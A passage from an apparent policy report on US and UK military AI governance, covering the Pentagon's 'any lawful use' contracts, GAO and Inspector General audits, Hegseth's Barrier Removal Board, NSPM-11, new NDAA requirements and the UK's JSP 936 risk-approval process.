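Security requirements have a firmer legal basis. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires DoD to develop a security framework for AI, covering dangers such as insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering. DoD must then amend the DFARS or take similar action to apply the framework to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Until it does, the framework binds no contractor. DoD must also weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow AI down. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that DoD will favour speed, since Hegseth wrote in January that moving too slowly is riskier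 than "imperfect alignment". A progress report to Congress was due by June 16, 2026.

### Who ends up managing the risk?

One argument from procurement law is that requiring a supplier to allow every lawful use moves risk management from the supplier to the government. A supplier with a usage policy can control its risk by refusing uses it has not tested. Without that option, only the government can decide whether a particular use is safe, so the government has to do the testing and bear the consequences.

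Liability law also gives suppliers that have lost the right to refuse a use a good reason to put their doubts in writing. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Written warnings might still not protect the supplier, because the government rarely writes or approves the specifications of a general-purpose model that a company also sells to the public.

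The argument is right about decisions on use, but suppliers were managing less risk before than it implies. According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see DoD's prompts, had no technical means of enforcing its two limits, and did not run or supervise pre-deployment tests. DoD and its cloud providers already did most of the daily work of managing risk. The two limits were crude by comparison, but they applied before any testing and did not depend on a busy programme office noticing a problem.

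Suppliers keep or take on other risks. Section 1513 will make contractors responsible for more of their models' security. If a closed model makes dangerous mistakes, only its developer can retrain it, so the government still depends on the developer for fixes, whatever the contract's terms on use.

A more serious objection is that the government took on decisions about use before it had the means to make them well. Hegseth wanted the "any lawful use" clause in place by July 2026, but DoD's operational test manual still excludes generative AI, and DOT&E has lost much of its staff. Section 1533 of the same defence act gives DoD until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models, including their compliance with ethical principles. The first assessments are due by January 2028 and are required only for systems with at least 500 users a year. If a targeting cell of 40 people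 used a model for a purpose its developer considers unsafe, the model might never qualify for assessment.

A contract that allows any lawful use could still address part of this problem by requiring the supplier to list the uses for which it had tested the model and found it unfit. A named official would have to sign before a unit used the model for any of them. The military would keep the final decision, and an investigator would know who had made it. Neither the January memo nor NSPM-11 requires such a list, so the contracting officer would have to ask for one.

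## What have US auditors found?

A signature in a project's file matters only if someone can withhold it beforehand or inspect it afterwards. People call both checks audits. A project must stop if it doesn't get approval before fielding, whereas inspectors usually arrive after officials have made their decisions and can only report what they find.

The Pentagon has several approval processes, but none tests every AI system against the principles. Senior reviewers can stop an autonomous weapon, lawyers can object to an unlawful one, and security officials can keep software off official networks. The Air Force's engine model needs only the security approval.

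The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General do most of the auditing. The Inspector General works inside the department but has a statutory right to see its records and question its staff. The Secretary can halt an Inspector General's audit of sensitive operations or intelligence on national security grounds, but Congress must then be told. Neither organisation can stop a system, but both make recommendations and keep each one open until they are satisfied with what DoD has done.

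GAO published a framework for auditing AI in June 2021, 16 months after DoD adopted its principles. According to a 2025 GAO statement, the framework's four parts (governance, data, performance and monitoring) cover a system from design to continuous monitoring. Agencies do not have to follow it. GAO has used it to examine a Department of Homeland Security system that detects personal information, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. The department had fully adopted four of 11 practices and partly adopted five. It had not documented where its data came from or assessed whether they were reliable. These findings are specific enough for engineers to act on, but GAO's main reviews of AI at the Pentagon have dealt more with strategies, guidance and staffing.

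### How many AI systems does DoD have?

Congress required the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the offices that later became CDAO, to produce a first inventory of DoD's AI projects in 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2022 report on AI for weapons, summarised the inventory. (GAO has given most of its reports on military AI the same main title, so the dates matter.) The Army had the most projects, followed by the Navy with 215, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). The Air Force had 80, the Marine Corps 33 and other defence organisations about 125. Only about 39 of the Navy's projects had procurement money.

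The inventory left out classified projects and those that DoD paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, which cover day-to-day costs. It could therefore have omitted an engine model that mechanics were relying on.

GAO conducted a broader review for *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2022), examining nine AI strategies and plans, interviewing officials and surveying the whole department. It found that the strategies did not fully describe the resources DoD needed or the risks of adopting AI. It also found that DoD had no complete plan for finishing the inventory and had not defined who was responsible for what. DoD agreed with all seven recommendations, and GAO has closed six as implemented.

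However, a closed recommendation may prove very little. GAO asked DoD to consider the practices in its framework when writing future strategies, and closed the recommendation because the 2023 strategy included the framework's four parts. GAO also recommended a plan to bring users onto a shared development platform, but accepted alternatives after DoD abandoned the platform. It closed the recommendation on the inventory once DoD supplied a roadmap. This was fair because GAO had asked for a plan, but the inventory remained unfinished.

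In February 2026, CDAO officials counted 378 AI use cases and told GAO that the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The 2021 figures add up to more than 660, but they count projects rather than use cases, so the two totals do not show whether DoD's use of AI has grown. GAO noted in a 2025 report on generative AI that civilian agencies have to submit inventories of their AI use cases but DoD is exempt.

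### Missing rules and missing staff

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) found that DoD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no timetable for writing any. GAO gathered information from 13 companies about how they buy AI and compared it with DoD's documents. Some of the companies stressed the need to settle rights over data and intellectual property during negotiations. GAO recommended that DoD write department-wide guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own. The services are waiting for the department, so its delay holds up all four recommendations. In November 2024 the Air Force expected to finish its guidance by January 2026. GAO still lists the Air Force recommendation as open but has published no later update on it.

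In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, an in-depth review of 13 AI purchases at the Department of Defense and three civilian agencies. The agencies' policies did not require officials to collect lessons from these purchases, so an official who had negotiated a good testing clause did not have to share it. GAO recommended that each agency add this requirement, and all four agreed.

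*Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), GAO's review of plans, laws and guidance on the AI workforce, also found that DoD could not fully identify the people who worked on AI or the posts that needed AI skills. Without this information, DoD cannot tell whether it has enough people to test and monitor its models. DoD planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but said it would need more money.

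The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found similar disorder in CDAO's own rules. The evaluators had planned to cover how CDAO buys and develops AI as well as how it makes policy, but they kept only the policy part because so much of the policy was unfinished. CDAO's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four offices that CDAO had replaced, and the draft rules dealt with only six of those documents. CDAO and the department's chief information officer disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

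CDAO replied that it was already following written guidance and could oversee its strategy without a formally approved plan. It accepted the evaluators' main concern, that DoD might not be getting the full benefits of AI. The evaluators interviewed officials and read documents, but did not examine whether any system complied with the principles.

GAO also found that DoD-wide policies for testing weapons of all kinds were not fully consistent with good practice, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' opinions throughout, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a Military.com article from December. GAO made 13 recommendations.

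### Ten systems under examination

The most useful public audit so far is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of October 14, 2026, because GAO asked about particular systems. In the summer of 2025 it surveyed ten parts of DoD, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, about one use of AI each. The ten included target recognition and counter-camouflage projects, as Eisner reported for NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). EconoTimes listed the main results:

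- Four respondents reported no requirements for their system that matched the tenets in Deputy Secretary Hicks's 2021 memo.
- Four said their offices had not identified any operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.
- Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

The first result matters most because Hicks had told staff to include responsible AI in all applicable requirements. Four years later, the department seems to have found it easier to create an oversight body than to write a requirement.

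GAO warned that the results do not represent the whole department. Even if GAO had chosen the ten systems at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 12% and 74%. The organisations also supplied the answers themselves, so a respondent might have overlooked a minimum accuracy requirement in a specification because nobody had labelled it "responsible AI", or might have described a committee that rarely met.

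The respondents also described practical obstacles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Marine Corps said responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models, much as DIU had found in its pilots.

GAO also found that the working council Hicks created did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter setting out its duties or meeting schedule. CDAO officials blamed other work, including the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four parts of DoD told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration might have eased. CDAO's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep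 pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The ten posts included one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. Neither recommendation would require the four projects that lack matching requirements to write them. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May 2026.

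| Audit | Recommendations to DoD | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, March 2022: strategies and inventory | 7 | Six closed. The one on roles is open, and DoD expects to finish in April 2027 |
| GAO, June 2023: guidance for buying AI | 4 | One partly addressed, three open |
| GAO, December 2023: AI workforce | 3 | One partly addressed, two open |
| Inspector General, November 2024: CDAO policy | 2 | One closed. The one on CDAO's charter and AI policy is under follow-up |
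| GAO, December 2025: weapons testing policy | 13 | Progress unclear |
| GAO, January 2026: lessons from AI purchases | 1 | DoD agreed, progress unclear |
| GAO, October 2026: responsible AI | 2 | DoD agreed, both open |

DoD agreed fully with most of these recommendations and partly with the three on the workforce, so open disagreement does not explain the delays. GAO cannot set a deadline, so DoD can agree to a recommendation without having to act on it soon.

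### Has a principle ever changed a programme?

The main findings of these audits include no case in which an official stopped, delayed, redesigned or refused a system and gave one of the principles as the reason. A record of such a case would be good evidence that the principles affect decisions. DIU reported none from its pilot projects, and a clear example is hard to find in other public sources, though there may have been one.

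DoD has withdrawn AI systems for other reasons. In January 2026, ExecutiveGov reported that the Air Force was phasing out its chatbot, NIPRGPT. The article covered plans for GenAI.mil, the department-wide platform, so the Air Force may simply have been replacing one tool with another. In the best-known case, DoD removed Claude and complained that the supplier had imposed too many limits.

Some cases may be hard to recognise. If the Army cancelled a munition because it missed too many tanks, the file would probably record a failed performance test, not a breach of the reliability principle. The Army might have cancelled it for the same reason in 2015. A refusal on grounds of traceability or bias would be clearer evidence, because older tests covered these less thoroughly. The principles may also lead a team to drop a bad idea before it has a budget or a name. Auditors could find such cases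 by asking teams what they had changed and checking the answers against dated designs.

### What the public cannot see

Much of the evidence about individual systems, including AI tools that analysts use, is secret. GAO's March 2022 report is the public version of a sensitive report from February, and it omits information that DoD wanted to withhold. In June 2026 the DoW (formerly DoD) Inspector General's memo *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* announced that the office would check on unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports. Two of the five are classified. They cover intelligence agencies' use of language technology and how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has integrated Maven, the image-recognition programme. The other three cover CDAO's policies and quantum technologies.

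Members of Congress with the right access can still read these classified reports and question officials. But researchers, suppliers and allied governments cannot learn from the mistakes the reports describe, and voters cannot tell whether Congress acted.

### What an audit would have to examine

An auditor with full access who finds a completed form still learns only that someone completed it. CDAO could test whether its Toolkit improves systems by randomly assigning 40 similar projects to use it either this year or next. Testers who did not know each project's group could then compare the systems' error rates.

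Instead of relying on survey answers, GAO could also draw systems at random from the 378 and check whether the version in use is the one that testers examined. If the first 54 all matched, GAO could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the 378 did. This would test traceability, but it would not show whether the original tests were any good. GAO would need access to the classified systems and a complete list to draw from, and CDAO officials doubt that their list is complete.

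## Which US requirements survived the policy changes of 2025 and 2026?

GAO's latest audit measured the Pentagon against responsible AI guidance that earlier leaders wrote, mostly between 2020 and 2023. The administration that took office in January 2025 wanted to get AI to troops much faster, so it had a reason to remove any rule that caused delay. Which rules it kept is a good test of how durable each kind of rule is.

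### Hegseth's January 2026 memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026, and the Department of War released it three days later. The memo called for "any lawful use" terms in contracts and set up seven "pace-setting projects", which range from new ways of fighting with AI to the GenAI.mil platform. Hegseth told CDAO to measure how quickly the projects deploy and update their systems, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions, but he did not ask for any measure of how often the systems fail.

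He told the department to eliminate "blockers", including obstacles in testing, certification, contracting and security approvals (ATOs). Staff were to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering had to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which may waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one not set by an act of Congress.

The Board can waive non-statutory requirements, which include most of the rules on military AI. The operational test manual is non-statutory, so the Board could excuse the Air Force from testing its engine model on data the developer has never seen. The Board cannot waive the statute on operational testing, but that statute covers only major programmes. ATOs are partly statutory, because a statute requires agencies to secure their information systems while executive policy sets most of the approval procedure.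 The memo does not require the Board to record its reasons, set an end date for a waiver or tell Congress. There appears to be no public count of the waivers it has granted.

Some of the changes are sensible. For example, Hegseth wanted faster ATO "reciprocity", in which one part of DoD accepts a security approval that another has granted. If the Air Force has approved the engine model, the Navy gains little by repeating the security review for a similar network.

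Hegseth also told CDAO to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, a goal that is harder to reconcile with testing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If half of those vendors released a new model every three months, evaluators would have to examine 16 models a year, or about one every three weeks. The test manual is of little help to them because it excludes generative AI.

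### Two meanings of "responsible AI"

In the memo, Hegseth put his demands for objective models and "any lawful use" terms under the heading of responsible AI. He went further in a speech on January 12, saying "Gone are the days of equitable AI", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. This definition overlaps with the principle of reliability but omits traceable methods and the ability to switch a system off.

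The memo neither mentions nor repeals the five principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the memo also does not explicitly rescind earlier policy on human control. CDAO kept the principles and the Toolkit on its website in 2026. In October, GAO still described responsible AI as DoD's way of implementing the principles. Hegseth rejected the principle of equity in a speech, but a speech cannot amend a directive, so the officials who review autonomous weapons must still check that principle.

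This may change, because Hegseth ordered CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memo. Until CDAO finishes, DoD has two accounts of responsible AI, and a programme manager short of time can choose the less demanding one.

### Fewer people to do the checking

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he told the office's acting head to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" immediately.

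DOT&E lost outside expertise as well as staff. Hegseth ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre, then received a notice ending all its work for DOT&E, CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

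Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the cuts would cost service members' lives (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. This is good evidence that oversight has weakened. It is less clear that troops are in more danger, since the services still test their own weapons and may catch faults themselves.

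Hegseth did not need Congress to change the law. The statute requires the Director to have sufficient professional staff, but sets no number.

It is unclear how many of the ten posts in CDAO's responsible AI division were filled before 2025, so the new leadership may not have caused all of the shortage that Oliverio reported. But the new leadership did move CDAO down a level in August 2025, from reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary to reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The direct reporting line was part of a 2021 arrangement intended to produce an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*.

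The same under secretary is responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, so one person supervises both the office that writes AI guidance and the board that can waive it.

### What the president repealed and ordered

On June 5, 2026, President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The memorandum's companion framework had prohibited some uses of AI in national security. It also required agencies to assess the risks of high-impact systems and test them in realistic conditions, although officials could waive these steps in particular cases.

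The new memorandum has four pillars. Under "adoption" and "adaptation", the White House told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and use commercial and open-source AI. Under "assurance", agencies must test AI and make sure it is reliable, robust, controllable and "steerable", so that people can shape its behaviour towards chosen objectives. Under "accountability", commanders and agency heads must answer for protecting privacy and constitutional rights, and agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. This resembles DoD's principle that staff remain responsible for AI, but covers only those obligations.

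Commentators disagreed about which pillars would matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* described speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The privacy group EPIC dismissed the promises about civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

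The White House gave the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. Kane and Chaudhry therefore overstate their case when they object that the White House put no office in charge of assurance, but they are right that it directed no money to assurance. The White House also did not name an official who must confirm that a particular system meets the standard, and the memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

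The assurance pillar of NSPM-11 may still limit the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the department's rules but presumably not an order from the president. The Board could excuse the engine model from one test without violating NSPM-11, but not from all testing. This is a low minimum, because the White House did not specify what counts as passing.

Biden's rules ended at once, but the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems had until September 3 to issue a new governance policy to replace them. The White House asked them to keep the policy consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies, which require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. The new policy could therefore restore much of what the president repealed.

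### What Congress added

While the Pentagon was loosening its own rules, Congress added new duties in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. Section 1533 requires a team led by CDAO to write the standard framework for assessing AI models, but leaves the pass marks to the department. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of major milestones, so Congress should learn of delays even if the public does not.

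Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work). The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it. The committee must propose how DoD should evaluate and adopt such systems, and what guardrails would preserve appropriate human decision-making. It has no staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months, so it could write its report after three or four meetings. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the plans. Basumallik and colleagues think such attention from Congress could keep the committee from becoming a formality.

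| Source of the deadline | Task | Due | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | Set up the Steering Committee | April 1, 2026 | No public sign by June 30 |
| Section 1533 | Set up the assessment team | June 1, 2026 | Not publicly known |
| January memo | Demonstrate the seven pace-setting projects | July 9, 2026 | No, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
| NSPM-11 | Issue a governance policy and a classified annex | September 3, 2026 | Not publicly known |
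| NSPM-11 | Speed up procurement of new models, and write the assurance strategy | October 3, 2026 | Not publicly known |
| Section 1533 | Appoint leads for specialised areas | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Section 1535 | Send the committee's report to Congress | January 31, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Section 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Section 1533 | Assess major AI systems | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |

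The table shows that adoption is moving much faster than assessment. Under Hegseth's 30-day goal, a model released in December 2026 should reach users in January 2027. The framework for assessing it is due in June 2027, and the first assessments are due in January 2028. DoD can test the model in the meantime, but each programme will have to choose its own standard.

### Could the Board waive Directive 3000.09?

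The wording of the January memo seems to allow the senior review of autonomous weapons to be waived. No statute requires the review, and Hegseth counts any policy that inhibits "rapid experimentation and fielding" as a blocker.

The best argument against this reading is that the directive itself lets only the Deputy Secretary waive the review, and only for urgent military need. When a specific rule conflicts with a general one, lawyers usually follow the specific one. If they did so here, the Board could only pass a request to the Deputy Secretary. But Hegseth outranks the Deputy Secretary and signed his memo three years after the directive, so the department's lawyers could decide that the Board's power prevails. There is no public sign that the Board has tried to waive the review.

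It matters who grants the waiver because the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering has one of three votes before a weapon enters development. If the Board could waive the review, he could use that power to get around a refusal by the other two officials.

Congress might also be told less about waivers. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice to the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, according to Basumallik and colleagues, so the committees need not wait for the department's yearly report. The notice must be unclassified and give the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. But the heading of the new provision, in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, refers to waivers "issued under" DoD guidance on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon could argue that the Board acts under the January memo instead, so the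 notice requirement does not apply. This would defeat the purpose of the law, and Congress could prevent it by requiring notice of any waiver of the directive, whoever grants it.

### Does legal form explain what survived?

The table sorts the main instruments by what happened to them between January 2025 and early December 2026.

| Outcome | Instrument | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Repealed | National Security Memorandum 25 and its guidance | Presidential memorandum |
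| Repealed | JCIDS, the joint process for approving requirements | Department process |
| In force, but the Board can waive it | Operational test manual | Department manual |
| In force, but the Board can waive much of it | ATO procedure | Mostly executive policy |
| In force, and the Board may be able to waive it | Directive 3000.09 | Department directive |
| Unchanged | The five principles | Secretary of Defense memorandum, repeated in Directive 3000.09 |
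| Unchanged | Responsible AI Toolkit | Voluntary guide |
| Unchanged | Operational testing of major programmes | Statute |
| Strengthened | Notice to Congress of autonomous weapon waivers | Statute |
| Strengthened | Assessment of AI models | Statute |
| Strengthened | Government control over suppliers' updates | Presidential memorandum |

Whether a requirement survived depended partly on its legal form. One president cancelled another's memorandum and Hegseth made the department's own rules waivable, each by signing a document. Neither could cancel the 1980s statute on operational testing or make it waivable that way. The newer statutes are poor evidence that statutes last, because Congress passed them in December 2025 and no later administration has had a chance to resist them.

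The principles do not fit this explanation. An earlier defense secretary adopted them in a memorandum, which Hegseth could have cancelled just as easily, yet they survived unchanged. Leaders in a hurry probably had little reason to repeal them because they delayed no programme, unlike the requirements Hegseth called blockers, which could hold up a system.

DOT&E does not fit either. A statute protects its duties, and Hegseth left them in place but removed more than half of the people who carried them out. The same could happen to section 1533, which depends on an office that does not expect to fill its vacancies. A requirement is therefore most likely to last if the people it delays can neither waive it nor cut the budget of those who enforce it. Few of the Pentagon's AI rules meet both conditions.

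### When delay costs lives

The department defends the waivers by arguing that delay itself endangers soldiers. Lopez reported Hegseth as saying that barriers to testing, security approval and contracting now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". When a tool arrives late, troops face a danger that it could have reduced, and test reports seldom record the people harmed by the delay.

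Skipping a test can be the right choice. Suppose software that warns of incoming drones would prevent two casualties a month if it worked, and a test that would find any fault takes three months. If the software is sound, testing it first delays it by three months, leading to six casualties it would have prevented. If it is faulty, assume that fielding it untested causes ten extra casualties before anyone notices. Skipping the test is then the better choice only if the chance of a fault is below 37.5%.

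The decision depends on that chance, which officials can estimate only from earlier tests, similar systems and reports from the field, and they need testers to do it. The procurement law article *Governance as a “Blocker”* mainly objects that the power to waive rules has outgrown the capacity to oversee the results. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the acquisition workforce just as Hegseth's memo requires more judgment from it. The article describes this gap as a risk to the integrity of procurement, because each programme can negotiate an exception to a check that used to apply to everyone.

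Kane and Chaudhry accept more of DoD's case. They think many of the barriers should have been removed long ago, but that DoD has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. The scale of use makes that capacity urgent. In the war with Iran, US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven platform, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 1% of such a list were wrong, people would have to catch ten mistakes in a day.

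They also argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption. Troops may defer too readily to a model that gives confident answers with exact coordinates, or they may come to distrust it and stop using it. Both problems are easier to avoid if users know where the model tends to fail. Hegseth wants wide use as well as speed, so this argument should matter to him even if he discounts the ethical ones.

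The Board could waive a test and still collect evidence about how well the system works. It could let units use the drone software for three months alongside their existing warning system, require them to log every missed drone and false alarm, and end the waiver automatically unless testers had reviewed the logs. Congress could also extend the 30-day notice for autonomous weapons to every testing waiver the Board grants. The committees would then know how often the Board waives tests and which systems went into service untested.

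## How does the UK Ministry of Defence apply its principles?

The UK Ministry of Defence applies one binding policy to autonomous weapons and its other AI. The Pentagon, by contrast, requires a review of some autonomous weapons but has mostly voluntary questions about the ethics of its other AI. The UK policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers weapons, image recognition, logistics planning and language models for human resources. The Ministry issued it to staff by May 2024 and published Part 1, the directive, that November.

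### What "must" means

All Ministry staff, including researchers, buyers, testers and users, must apply JSP 936 from the moment someone sees a possible use for AI until the system is retired. JSP 936 does not bind suppliers directly, so project teams have to pass its requirements on to them through contracts. Search engines and predictive text are out of scope, and so are office tools such as Microsoft Copilot when their output carries little risk.

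In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as possible. Even compulsory actions allow some flexibility. The cover note describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply have to understand the risk and plan how to comply. A team may also "tailor" requirements that its system cannot meet, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk.

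JSP 936 does not name anyone who must approve tailoring of its rules, unlike the Pentagon's rule on waiving the senior review. But the extra risk from tailoring should count towards the project's risk rating, so a large departure from the rules could send the decision to someone more senior.

### Who approves at each level of risk

Every project needs an ethical risk assessment at the start, and another whenever a change in its scope or outputs alters the risk. The team judges how likely each harm is and how serious it would be, then gives the project one of five overall ratings.

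| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The Ministry reorganised itself in 2025, so some of these approvers may have changed.

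The Ministry gives "special attention" to AI that contributes to the use of physical force and to novel and contentious uses. The wording leaves it unclear whether teams must refer all such projects to the Ministry's AI policy unit or only those with a high rating.

Staff must stop developing or using a system that is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, and may restart only once they can manage the risk. They must also not adopt AI whose behaviour is too uncertain for anyone to provide adequate assurance. The Pentagon's Toolkit contains no prohibitions as strong as these. However, the Ministry does not say who must order the halt.

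### What a project has to show

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and record where all data came from | Check that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
| Testing | Show that the AI works across its intended conditions and behaves safely outside them. After an update, test old and new behaviour | Give evidence that the testing was sufficient |
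| Safety | Analyse the hazards that AI adds and include them in the system's safety case | Consider how people and other systems are likely to behave around it |
| Security | Analyse threats such as poisoned data, and report remaining weaknesses to the person who owns the risk | Give attackers as few openings as practicable |
| Suppliers | Require suppliers to show that they are competent for the task | Consider contract terms on access to data, algorithms and models |
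| Use | Monitor performance and operating conditions at an appropriate rate | Have an expert check outputs that support risky decisions |

These requirements apply to generative AI and reinforcement learning, both of which the Pentagon's operational test manual excludes. However, the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in February 2025, experts discussing AI agents with officials noted that existing benchmarks were not yet effective for testing a range of performance.

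The British rules on data are looser than the American ones. The Pentagon's testers need a set of data that the developers never see. A British project must give its verification team separate data, but it has to collect those data separately only "where possible". A project could film one set of drone flights and divide the footage into three. The verification images would show much the same fields and weather as the training images, so the results would probably overstate how well the software works.

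Projects must define performance targets and show that the AI meets them, and they must show this with more confidence when failure would be more dangerous. The Ministry sets no numbers. If AI replaces a person or an older system, the team must consider whether the existing target is still acceptable, and it may be able to argue that the AI is at least as good overall.

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a neural network made a particular decision, so it relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. This approach is sensible for a vehicle detector, which a team can test on thousands of images, but less so for a planning tool whose advice commanders use only a few times a year.

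### Rating a vehicle detector

Suppose the British Army wants software that flags armoured vehicles in drone video. Unlike Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 covers such software even when it is not part of a weapon. It lists object detection for surveillance as an example of the AI it covers.

The team identifies the Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), takes legal advice and lists everyone the software could affect. The list includes the analysts, the soldiers who rely on their reports, enemy crews and civilians who drive similar-looking vehicles.

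The team then rates the risk with a toolkit from Part 2 of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics training site, confirms that Part 2 is not available to the public. The best public description is in the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) for September. Teams begin with a quick assessment, using five questions, question sheets on the principles and a library of examples. If the risk is medium or higher, they consult specialists and others with a stake in the project. High risks need more senior approval, with support from ethics experts. The team records the expected benefits, risks and remedies in a log.

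The worst danger is that the software mistakes a farm lorry for an armoured vehicle and somebody attacks the lorry. Suppose the drones film 400 civilian vehicles a day and the software wrongly flags 20 of them (5%). An analyst checks each alert against another source and rejects 19, so one false report a day reaches the targeting staff, who make their own checks. The team might rate the risk as severe without these checks and moderate with them.

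JSP 936 bases the level of approval on "residual" risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. The lower rating therefore applies, and the Army itself can approve the software. But if tired analysts reject only 16 of the 20 false alerts, four false reports a day reach the targeting staff. The true risk might then be major, in which case the decision should have gone to a body outside the Army.

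Using residual risk to decide who approves a project rewards teams for adding safeguards and spares senior officials from studying every project that would be dangerous without them. But the team has to estimate how well its safeguards will work before testing them, and a team in a hurry has a reason to be optimistic. The Ministry could instead use the risk without safeguards to choose the approver, who would then consider the residual risk when deciding whether to approve the project.

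Testing the analysts matters as much as testing the software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a December 2025 meeting at which Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) told the Ministry's advisers that false information from such tools causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. He argued that efforts to reduce the risk must therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard an output. The Army could test this by planting false alerts during a long shift and counting how many the analysts reject.

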